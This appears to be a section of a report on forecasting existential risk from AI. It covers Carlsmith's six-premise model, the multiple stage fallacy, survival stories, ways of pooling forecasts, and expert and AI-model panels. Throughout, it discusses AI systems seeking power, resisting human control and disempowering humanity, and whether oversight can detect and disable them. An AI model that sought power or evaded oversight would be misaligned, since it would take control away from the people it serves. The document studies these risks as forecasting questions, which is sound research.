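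### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known calculation by steps is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. It estimates the probability that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070 and that this will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith split the question into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true.

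1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from power over people: 65%. He based this on his own forecast of AI progress and on research by colleagues.
2. There will be strong incentives to build such systems: 80%. His main doubt was whether useful work requires planning systems at all, since collections of specialized tools might do it.
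3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40%. He expected full alignment to be very difficult. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and he thought testing would expose many problems in advance.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%. He expected smaller accidents to come first, so this premise requires that people respond to them inadequately.
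5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%. A trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which is still very far from the end of human control.
6. The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit all six premises, and a year later he put the risk above 10%.

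None of these inputs is extreme, but modest changes to all of them change the product a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each step, capped at 100%, gives 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00, or about 13%. Subtracting ten points from each gives about 1.6%. Two forecasters who differ by at most 20 points on each step can therefore differ by a factor of eight on the product. The lowest steps matter most, because raising a 40% step to 50% increases the product by a quarter, while raising the 95% step to 100% increases it by about a twentieth. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. He also reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

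The breakdown lets a forecaster see which premises a development affects. Someone who now considers the first two settled, because companies build and sell AI agents, can set both to 100%. If the same development hasn't changed her other four estimates, the overall probability becomes 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 9.9%.

Open Philanthropy later paid for a review of the premises by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. In May 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment collected their answers and took the median for each step. Each running product in the table is the probability that all the steps up to that point happen.

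| Step | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable planning systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
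| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

After three steps, the superforecasters' estimate was twice the report's. They gave 42% to a world that has the means and the motive to build these systems and in which safe ones are much harder to make, but they expected people in that world to cope. They disagreed most with the report about whether a trillion-dollar failure would grow into the loss of all human control, which they gave 5% instead of 40%. The disagreement in the last row is partly about values, since it depends on how good a future under AI control would be, so the report's author was especially reluctant to defer to them on it. Their reviews didn't change his overall estimate much.

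The superforecasters' own overall estimate was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. This gap isn't necessarily a mistake, because the median of everyone's products can differ from the product of the medians when the forecaster in the middle on one step is not in the middle on the next, as is often the case. They also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. That answer doesn't conflict with the 1%, because the question allows 130 more years and assumes that the technology is built in time.

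### The multiple stage fallacy

Many critics of the 5% think the method itself pushes estimates down. Their standard example is the election forecaster Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2016 Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six hurdles and gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. After Trump had passed four, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this error the multiple stage fallacy, and Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his account of how it happens.

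Yudkowsky thinks the main problem is that people forget to condition the probability of each step on the earlier steps having happened. Suppose a jar holds marbles of one color, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. The chance of drawing ten blue marbles in a row is 1/3, because if the first is blue, the rest must be too. Someone who multiplies 1/3 by itself ten times gets about 1 in 59,000. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had made a milder version of this mistake by imagining the Trump he already believed in at every hurdle, instead of a Trump who had just surprised him by clearing the earlier ones.

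Estimating a step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened is hard. To answer the fifth question in the AI report, its author had to imagine a world in which the first four premises had come true, though he gave that only a 14% chance. In that world, people who had worried more than he did would have been right more often than he expected, so he should trust them more on the fifth question, even if he couldn't say what they had understood. A single belief can also affect several steps. Someone who thinks AI abilities arrive in sudden jumps will expect alignment to be harder and takeover to be easier. If alignment turns out to be hard, that is some evidence for jumps, so her estimate for takeover should rise too.

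People may also set each step's probability too low because a high number feels arrogant. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that this danger is greatest for readers who have studied overconfidence. When the markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the nomination, they must have implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the party's convention. Without a market price to point to, a forecaster who said 90% would have sounded reckless. Someone who refuses to go above 80% on any step can't give more than 11% to an event with ten steps. If each step had a 99% chance, the event's probability would be about 90%.

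The last complaint is that the catastrophe might happen in another way. The product gives the probability that all six premises are true, and Carlsmith accepted that this is only a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. Researchers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system that doesn't meet his definition might still seek power. He also left out people using AI to seize power for themselves. However, he thought the omitted routes to an AI takeover were minor, and wrote that he would be a lot less worried about the next half-century if any of his premises proved false.

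These warnings concern the inputs. Multiplication is still valid, because the probability that six premises are all true is exactly the product of their conditional probabilities. Some events do need many things to happen, and a forecaster who estimates the overall probability directly can easily overlook how many. As a check, Carlsmith reduced his argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He also restated it as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe and got a 95% chance of avoiding it. He warned that these checks were weak because he was by then used to thinking in terms of the six premises. In a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk were also close to the product of their estimates for the steps, but they gave both in one sitting and could have made them agree.

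Nate Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reached 77% from almost the same three premises. The two estimates differ by a factor of 17 but use the same number of steps, so the multiple stage fallacy can't explain the gap. It comes from what each man believes about alignment and about people's ability to respond.

Adding up routes can cause the opposite error. If a forecaster lists ten independent ways for AI to destroy humanity and gives each 5%, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the right figure for each was 1%, the total should have been about 10%. A forecaster who is uncomfortable going below 5% will make small overestimates like these, which accumulate across alternative routes just as small underestimates accumulate across required steps.

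### Multiplying the ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead describe four ways humanity might survive. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research that would make AI that powerful. If there is no plateau, the goals of powerful systems might still keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable systems whose goals would lead them to destroy it (oversight).

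Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. The calculation therefore multiplies the four probabilities of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have failed. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing weighted coins, up to four of them, when one head is enough to survive. They calculate the result for several imaginary forecasters, whose estimates of each safeguard's chance of success appear below.

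| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for any one safeguard differ by a factor of nine.

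Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%", without choosing a single figure. They reject the strong optimist's view because each safeguard faces a serious obstacle. AI research keeps attracting money and talent, and a ban would need worldwide agreement even though each country could gain by continuing. Powerful systems might compete with people for resources and resist human control. Oversight would have to become more reliable as the systems became more capable, but its reliability has limits. They also show how much confidence a low estimate requires. If there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus saves humanity, there is a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep the total risk below 5%, alignment and oversight together would then need a better than 75% chance of preventing disaster.

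Cappelen and colleagues' 5% isn't directly comparable with the 5% from the six premises, because it covers the next few thousand years rather than the period to 2070. A technical plateau lasting millennia deserves much less confidence than one lasting until 2070. They also count a drastic, lasting fall in population, or a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, as destruction.

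The floor of 5% also depends on the claim that no safeguard is very reliable. Someone who is 99% confident in alignment gets a total risk of at most 1%, whatever she thinks of the other three safeguards. Leaving out a route to survival makes this estimate too high, just as leaving out a route to catastrophe makes the six-premise estimate too low. If the moderate optimist thought of a fifth safeguard with a 50% chance of working, her estimate would drop from 6% to 3%. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that other survival stories are possible, but see no obvious reason why including them would vindicate the strong optimist.

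### Averaging over hypotheses

Suppose a forecaster has a 90% credence in a world where the risk of catastrophe is 1%, and a 10% credence in a world where it is 90%. Her overall probability is

(0.90 × 1%) + (0.10 × 90%) = 9.9%

Forecasters use this same rule to correct an estimate for the chance that its argument is flawed. She should bet at 9.9%, although neither of the worlds she considers possible has a risk close to that. About nine-tenths of the total comes from the world she thinks is less likely.

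The average therefore doesn't show how much she could gain by finding out more. Suppose a drastic precaution would remove the risk entirely but do as much harm as a 20% chance of the catastrophe. At a 9.9% risk, it isn't worth taking. If she could first learn which world she is in, she would take the precaution only in the dangerous one, and her expected loss would fall from 9.9% to (0.90 × 1%) + (0.10 × 20%) = 2.9% of the harm of a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the risk is 9.9% whichever account is right would gain nothing from learning which one is.

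The rival hypotheses have to be about something specific, such as how hard alignment is. A forecaster can reach a 10% risk by splitting credence evenly between a 1% risk and a 19% risk, or by putting 90% on a 0.1% risk and 10% on a 99.1% risk. Unless some fact separates the two worlds, the forecaster has no reason to prefer one split to the other. It also matters whether people can influence that fact. If the dangerous world is one in which careless companies can build AGI, governments may be able to make that world less likely, but they can't change how hard the mathematics of alignment is.

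Thinking in hypotheses also makes it easier to see what happens when a forecaster forgets to condition each step on the one before. Suppose catastrophe requires two steps, and each has a 20% chance if alignment is easy and an 80% chance if it is hard. If she gives easy and hard alignment equal credence, each step has a 50% chance on average, and 50% × 50% is 25%. But the risk is 4% if alignment is easy and 64% if it is hard, which averages to 34%. To get 34% from the steps, she has to raise the second from 50% to 68% once she assumes that the first has happened, and few people would make that adjustment intuitively.

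### An attempt to dissolve the risk

In a 2022 essay, a health economist used a simulation to argue that people had overestimated the risk from AI. The essay was an entry in a contest in which the Future Fund, a grantmaker, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates. The essay's headline figure was a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, assuming someone builds AGI.

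The estimate came from the survey of 42 people, who had answered questions closely modeled on the six premises. In each of 5,000 runs, the simulation picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Low results were common because one low answer keeps the product low, however high the other answers are. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise that.

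Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method in 2018 to study why astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the galaxy contains a million civilizations and a 50% chance that it contains only ours. The average is about half a million, but an empty sky would be no surprise, because the average doesn't determine how likely it is that we are alone. With AI, however, each run produces a probability of catastrophe. If someone thinks each run is equally likely to describe the real world, her credence in catastrophe is the ordinary average of those probabilities.

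That average was 9.65%. The essay reached 1.6% by using the geometric mean of the odds instead, which for *n* estimates is the *n*th root of the product of their odds, converted back into a probability. But 1.6% can't be the credence of someone who accepts the simulation, because if 5% of the possible worlds in the essay's distribution have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability.

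For the forecaster with two worlds, the geometric mean of the odds, weighted by her credences, is (1/99)^0.9 × 9^0.1, or about 0.02, which is a probability of about 2%. Suppose she relied on this figure and sold, for $3, a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens. By her own credences, she should expect to pay out $9.90 and so lose almost $7. The geometric mean also gives absurd results when one of the worlds has no risk at all. Even a 1% credence in such a world would make the mean zero, however dangerous she thought the other worlds were.

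The random mixing of respondents is a separate problem. Imagine that one person gives 10% for every step and another gives 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average to 47%. If a simulation chooses between them at random for each step, nearly every run combines the optimist's answers with the pessimist's, and the average falls to 2.6%. In reality, one of them probably has a better understanding of AI in general, so their answers shouldn't be mixed as if they were unrelated. In a reply to a commenter, the essay's author calculated what happens when each respondent's answers stay together:

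| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed at random | 9.6% | 1.6% |

So the same survey supports estimates from 1.6% to 17.3%, and most of that difference comes from the choice of average. The geometric mean was also unstable, rising from 1.6% to about 7% when the author dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question.

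The author replied that the choice between the averages mattered less than the shape of the distribution, and this part of the essay is more convincing. If a survey average of 10% combines many low estimates with a few very high ones, it makes sense to prepare separately for a safe world and a dangerous one, and to spend money on finding out which is real. Judging by the survey, the most useful question seemed to be whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over. The superforecasters also disagreed most with the original report on this question.

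### When each average is defensible

An ordinary average weighted by credence is the correct way to combine the estimates from one person's own hypotheses, because it follows directly from the rules of probability. Combining several forecasters' estimates is harder, because those rules don't determine how much one person should trust another.

The geometric mean of odds has advantages over the ordinary average for pooling forecasts. Suppose an outsider gives an event 10% while an insider with good information gives it 1 in 1,000. The ordinary average is about 5%, and it is still about 5% if the insider says 1 in 10,000, so the insider's extra confidence barely affects it. The geometric mean falls from 1.0% to 0.3%. If all the forecasters agree on the likelihood ratio of new evidence, the geometric mean also gives the same answer whether they pool their estimates before or after updating by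 Bayes' rule. With the ordinary average, the order matters. Forecasts of 10% and 1% average to 5.5%, which evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises to 10.4%. If each forecaster updates first, the average is 10.1%.

The geometric mean of odds has also performed better in tests than the ordinary average. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared methods using 1,300 people's forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions, and it had lower (better) Brier scores than the ordinary average or the median. In a later check of 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, it scored 0.116 and the ordinary average scored 0.122. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores by more than twice as much as switching from the ordinary average to the geometric mean did. Nobody can run the same test on forecasts of human extinction, and the two averages differ most for probabilities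 very close to 0 or 1, where tests need the most data.

The geometric mean of forecasters' odds can be a bad estimate when they disagree because at least one of them has the wrong model. Suppose one surveyor says that a house has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and another says 1 in 10 trillion. The geometric mean gives about 1 in 3 million, but nobody should sleep there without a very good reason to distrust the first surveyor. A sensible guest's estimate would be much closer to the ordinary average, 25%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the ordinary average against averaging log odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. It gives the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If she is sure that one of them has the right probability and thinks each is equally likely to be right, her credence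 should be 5.5%, whereas the geometric mean would give 3.2%.

The geometric mean is therefore most defensible when forecasters share a broad understanding of the question but have different evidence. If their models can't all be right, it is better to use an ordinary average, weighted by how much one trusts each person. Much of the disagreement about AI looks like a conflict between models. Soares and the superforecasters have mostly read the same arguments, but they disagree about how the technology and the people building it will behave.

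The original report gave 5% for a catastrophe by 2070, the superforecasters gave 1% and Soares gave 77%. With equal weights, the ordinary average of the three is 28% and the geometric mean of odds is 11%. Without Soares, they fall to 3% and 2.3%. Including him therefore raises the result by a factor of about five or more, whereas switching formulas changes it by a factor of less than three.

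## What panels, surveys and AI forecasters say, and how well they have predicted

Carlsmith and Soares each chose what to estimate and published a probability with an argument for it. In panels and surveys, many people answer the same question, with a fixed definition and deadline. The main current panel gives much lower figures than Soares or Hubinger, but the answers depend heavily on what the organizers ask and how.

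### Current estimates from experts and AI models

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year project in which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth survey ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines the catastrophe being forecast as an event that AI directly causes and that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave such an event a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

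LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, many of whom don't build AI. The experts included 63 computer scientists and 57 people who worked in industry. The rest were economists and think-tank researchers. Fifty-eight superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public also answered the survey.

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also began asking AI models for forecasts, through its *Automated AI Risk Outlook* (AIRO). AIRO uses the four models with the highest scores on an index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The headline figure is the median of the four answers.

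| Death of at least 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, LEAP experts (May–June 2026) | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Caused by AI, AIRO models (September 2026) | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Any cause, LEAP experts | – | 4.2% | 10% |
| Any cause, AIRO models | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

The two sets of forecasts also differ on timing. The experts' medians imply a nearly constant risk of somewhat under 0.1% a year for the rest of the century, while the models' medians imply about 0.3% a year from 2031 to 2050 and about half that afterwards.

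For 2050, the four models' answers ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The other two answers must therefore average 6%, and neither can be below 4.5%. So three of the models roughly agree, and Opus 5 is the exception. But the four answers aren't independent, because the models come from two companies, probably learned from much of the same text, and can find the same published forecasts online, including the expert panel's.

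If the experts' estimate of the risk rises evenly between 2030 and 2050, it reaches about 0.8% by September 2036, the deadline for Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. The gap is larger than the difference between these figures, because Hubinger's estimate is for extinction and the experts' is for a less severe outcome, the death of a tenth of humanity. The institute contrasts the experts' figures with a 25% chance of human extinction that it attributes to Amodei, although his estimate was not specifically about extinction.

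### Other events, other questions

The same experts gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI will drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Superforecasters usually give lower probabilities than experts for the end of civilization, but here they gave a slightly higher one. Lowering the threshold from the death of 10% of humanity to 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage raises the experts' probability from 2% to 62%.

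Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts see a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions. The figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, seeing how the group had answered before they answered again. It is much higher than the LEAP panel's 0.3% because it uses an intermediate threshold. LEAP's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, so a disaster that killed five million would fall far short of it. An AI could also gain dangerous capabilities without anyone dying, so one person could give 20% in one study and 0.3% in the other without contradiction.

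Surveys of AI researchers reach more people but ask less of each. The best-known one had responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Headlines reported its result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, although the question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* warns that the survey may have been biased toward an alarmist perspective.

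The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", rather than asking for probabilities. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title with "Our survey suggests not". This is compatible with a 5% median, because a researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and mass disinformation a 90% chance might well name disinformation as the bigger worry. People also answer an open question with what they think of first, but will give an opinion on extinction when asked about it, even if they have never considered it.

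*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This opinion about policy can't be converted into a probability. Someone might support a slowdown because she puts the risk of extinction at 2% and considers that intolerable, or because she expects AI to put people out of work.

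### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether experts and superforecasters could change each other's minds. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 participants went through four stages, first forecasting in private and later exchanging arguments in online teams. The organizers paid cash prizes for the explanations that teammates voted most useful.

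The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes combined. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes the medians for AI.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
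| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years because of AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Human extinction because of AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Each group's median for AI extinction is about a fifth to a quarter of its median for AI catastrophe, so the groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and less about whether anyone would survive one. The experts' 12% is more than twice the 5% that LEAP's experts gave in 2026, but they were different people, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

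After four months of argument, experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction from AI. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed the institute's research director about the result. The experts' forecast fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger didn't consider this much of a convergence, and said that news during the tournament might have moved the experts more than the superforecasters did.

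Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that the stalemate is less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, rather than weighing the evidence by Bayes' rule, and knew that the right answer would not emerge soon enough to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Those participants also overestimated how worried others were.

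Participants gave more ordinary reasons in the comments on the announcement. One said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another doubted that comment threads could resolve such complicated disagreements. However, a later project in which worried and skeptical forecasters spent much longer on each other's arguments also ended with little agreement.

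Selection may have widened the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which suggests that the experts who stayed were unusual. Selection could also have narrowed the gap. Karger said that three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong, and that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. He called the group a convenience sample, so its medians describe the people who volunteered.

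### How the response format changes the answer

The institute also asked the public the tournament's questions. Giving people examples of rare events and a "1-in-X" format lowered the median probability of human extinction from 5% to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to 1 in 30 million, although the arguments about AI had not changed.

Karger suspects that most people can't easily tell 2% from 1 in 300,000, because the uncertain events in their daily lives are rarely so unlikely. He mentions Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was an optimist about whether AI would cause extinction and then gave a probability of about 15%, which she seems to have considered unlikely.

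The lower answers aren't necessarily better. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that extinction is extremely unlikely, without a particular number in mind. The original test also changed both the examples and the format, and commenters on the announcement disagree about which had more effect. Showing the same examples as percentages to one group and as odds to another would help settle this.

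Examples can also improve an estimate by raising it. Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, which is closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. One success is weak evidence, but researchers can run this test on thousands of people because the right answers are known. They have no right answer for AI extinction, so they can't tell whether 2% or 1 in 30 million was the better response.

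As of September 2024, the institute had not repeated the test on experts or superforecasters. An employee expected a smaller effect, since most of the experts had already thought carefully about their views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But the effect on the public was so large that even a much smaller effect on these groups would matter. If a change of format made the experts' answers 100 times lower, their 3% would become 0.03%.

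### Medians and means

Panels usually report the median, the answer of the person in the middle. The mean of the same answers is often several times higher. Probabilities can't go below zero, so when most people give a small number, those who disagree can be only slightly lower but much higher. If 60 of 100 experts give 1% and the other 40 give 25%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10.6%.

The median protects against a few careless or extreme answers, but it can hide the views of a large minority and can jump when a modest number of experts change their minds. If 11 of the 60 optimists joined the pessimists, the median would go from 1% to 25%, while the mean would rise only to about 13%. The mean is the better summary for a reader who thinks each expert is equally likely to have the right model, for the same reasons that favor ordinary averages when models conflict.

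Samotsvety (2024), a team of forecasters with a strong record, published individual answers that show the same effect on a small scale. Three members put the probability of an accidental biological or chemical disaster at 10%, 2% and 0.8%. The median of these answers is 2% and the mean is 4.3%, and the team reported a geometric mean of 2.6%.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes only about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. A panel's median shows neither. The Forecasting Research Institute also had to revise a report after readers noticed that it had misdescribed the answers to a question that asked respondents to predict other people's judgments, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

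### What happened to the forecasts that could be scored

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. On the AI questions, both superforecasters and experts underestimated progress, superforecasters more so. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares this result with three tests of AI knowledge and reasoning on which models also did better than expected. Across the four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

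This is evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. They gave the olympiad result a probability of 8.6%, about 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65, which would be strong evidence if the questions were independent. But all four outcomes reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, so the evidence is much weaker.

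The experts lost their advantage on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than the public. Yet the typical individual in either group was no more accurate than a forecast of no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still wasn't clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

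Later forecasts also mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies expected slightly faster progress than occurred.

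| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
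| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

These misses are also correlated. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last, and his own forecasts assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. The acceleration lasted, so everyone who made that assumption was wrong on many questions at once. Forecasters did better on the effects of AI. Most correctly expected no large change in economic output or employment by now.

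That difference matters for catastrophe forecasts, which depend both on what AI can do and on how people respond. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises gave a lower overall probability than he did because they expected people to limit the damage. The missed forecasts give some reason to raise a low estimate, since faster progress leaves people less time to respond. But results on mathematics tests can't show whether the superforecasters were right about how people would cope.

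### How good the AI forecasters are

The case for taking AIRO seriously is that AI models have become good at forecasting. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test for comparing the two. Some of the test's questions come from data series such as stock prices and others from prediction platforms. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the top system, from Cassi AI, also ranks above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions, which more often concern novel, one-off events. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall.

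The institute last collected superforecasters' answers for the test in 2024 and relies on a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, has an interest in the outcome, but its objections are specific. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, though discussion and updating are central to their method. It also suspects that AI systems copy the market. Forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw.

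Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked whether anyone on ForecastBench could beat those prices. By August 2026 the test had scored 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters' median, and none reliably beat the price once he allowed for the number of forecasters tested. So a system can do very well on such questions by repeating a number that other people have worked out. It has no comparable price to copy for an AI catastrophe in 2050, because betting on one works badly.

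A more recent comparison also suggests that AI systems nearly match professional forecasters on short-range questions. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems by a statistically significant margin in the second quarter of 2025. In summer 2026 the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the professionals still beat every individual system.

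AIRO uses general-purpose models, while the record-setting systems are mostly specialized. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) puts the general models only about six months behind. AIRO's catastrophe forecasts depend on AI progress, and Alexander is more concerned about that subject, because both human and AI superforecasters keep making the same mistake about it. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it did so within months.

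### From short questions to distant ones

Some forecasting skill is general. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than the public on the tournament's short-range questions, which covered subjects from weapons to energy. Avoiding overconfidence, looking for comparable cases and considering opposing evidence should help on longer-range questions too. Karger suggests extending tests gradually, from the chance that lightning kills someone this year to the chance that it kills someone in 50 years, when technology may have changed the odds.

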